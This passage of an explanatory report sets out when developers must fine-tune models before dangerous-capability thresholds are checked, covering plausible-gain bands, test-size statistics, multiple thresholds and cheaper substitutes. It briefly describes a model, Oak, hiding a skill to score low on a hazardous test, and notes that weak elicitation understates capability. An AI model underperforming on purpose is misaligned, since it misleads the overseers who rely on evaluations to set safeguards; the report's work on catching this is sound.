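Here the plausible gain is the most that fine-tuning is likely to add to a model's score. With a threshold of 50 and a plausible gain of 15 points, the developer would have to fine-tune any model whose helpful-only score was at least 35 but below 50. These numbers and the scores in the table are illustrative.

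| Helpful-only score | Score after a 15-point gain | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Skips fine-tuning, because the model would stay below the threshold |
| 42 | 57 | Fine-tunes the model and uses the new score |
| 55 | 70 | Treats the model as over the threshold without fine-tuning it |

If the model that scored 42 rises to 46 after fine-tuning, it stays below the threshold. If it rises to 53, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or withhold the release, and would not have known this from the helpful-only test.

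The band should be wider when the test is small. On a 100-question test, the standard error is about 5 points for a model whose true score is 35, so the model could easily score 30 by chance. To include such a model 95% of the time, the developer would have to fine-tune any model that scores about 27 or higher. A larger test would allow a narrower band and might cost less than the extra training runs.

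Some policies have more than one threshold. If a second, more serious level began at 65, the model at 55 would need fine-tuning after all, because a 15-point gain could take it past that level.

A developer can use the same reasoning to decide when to measure how easily training restores a skill. Suppose a model scores 55 without its safeguards and 10 with them, and the developer wants to publish the weights because the released version is below 50. That decision depends on the safeguards, so the developer has to test how well they withstand retraining. If the model stays below 50 without safeguards even after fine-tuning, the developer can skip this test.

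### Estimating the gain in advance

The rule's weakness is its 15-point figure. Developers have to estimate the gain from fine-tuning before doing it, and that gain can differ between fields, as it did for gpt-oss. A single figure for every field would make developers fine-tune some models needlessly and exempt others that need it.

Published studies are an uncertain guide to the effects of fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that earlier work on how fine-tuning affects safety used limited and seemingly random experimental settings. They want researchers to choose settings that target a specific capability. Their criticism concerns the loss of safeguards, but estimates of dangerous capability have the same problem, since putting too little effort into training will make the plausible gain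 look small.

Even good earlier results provide only modest protection when there are few of them. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned five similar models, with gains of 4, 6, 9, 12 and 14 points, and takes 14 as the most it should expect. If the next model's gain comes from the same distribution, the chance that it will be larger than all *n* previous gains is:

1 / (*n* + 1)

With five earlier models, the chance is one in six, and the developer would need 19 to bring it down to 5%. The next model may also differ from the earlier ones in ways that make its gain larger.

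A low score can be a sign that fine-tuning will produce a large gain. A model that is hiding a skill, as Oak was, may score 20 on the helpful-only test and 60 after training, but the rule would exempt it from that training. Developers should therefore also fine-tune a model that scores much lower on a hazardous test than its results in related subjects would suggest.

The developer shouldn't set the plausible gain alone, because a lower figure would spare it work. A regulator could start with a generous figure for each field and require developers to fine-tune a random sample of the models the rule exempts. If one of those gained 25 points, the regulator would know to widen the band. An auditor would also have to know the threshold, which OpenAI did not give METR in the gpt-oss review.

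### Cheaper substitutes

A developer could add the plausible gain to the helpful-only score as a safety margin. The model at 42 would count as 57 and be over the threshold. This avoids the training run, but if fine-tuning would have added only 3 points, people lose a model that was below the threshold, or the developer pays for safeguards it didn't need. The margin can also let a dangerous model pass when the gain is larger than expected. A model that scored 33 would count as 48 and pass, even if an attacker could raise it to 53. The margin works best for a hosted model whose extra safeguards are cheap.

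Alternatively, the developer could, as a precaution, treat the model as over the threshold without estimating the gain. This is reasonable if the stronger safeguards are already in place, but it can be burdensome. When OpenAI took this precaution with Astra, it had to monitor all the model's tool use and delay work that didn't yet meet its security rules.

Precaution is hardest to apply to open-weight models, because the safest response may be not to publish the weights at all. It also leaves the developer without a measurement of the model's capabilities. A company that treats a model as High without testing it won't learn whether it is close to Critical, and may choose safeguards that are too weak.

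Testing a smaller model from the same family takes less computing and lets engineers find out which training works best. If the smaller model crosses the threshold after fine-tuning, the larger one very probably would too. A low result for the smaller model is poor evidence about the larger one, which may have knowledge or planning ability that the smaller one lacks. By contrast, a low result for the larger model is fairly good evidence about the smaller one. OpenAI concentrated on gpt-oss-120b because it was more capable than gpt-oss-20b.

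Results from an earlier model can also stand in for a new test if the earlier model was at least as capable in the hazardous field and the developer fine-tuned it well. OpenAI reran its o4-mini experiments on gpt-oss rather than rely on the earlier results. An old result stops being useful when the new model has learned more about that field or attackers have found a better way to train it.
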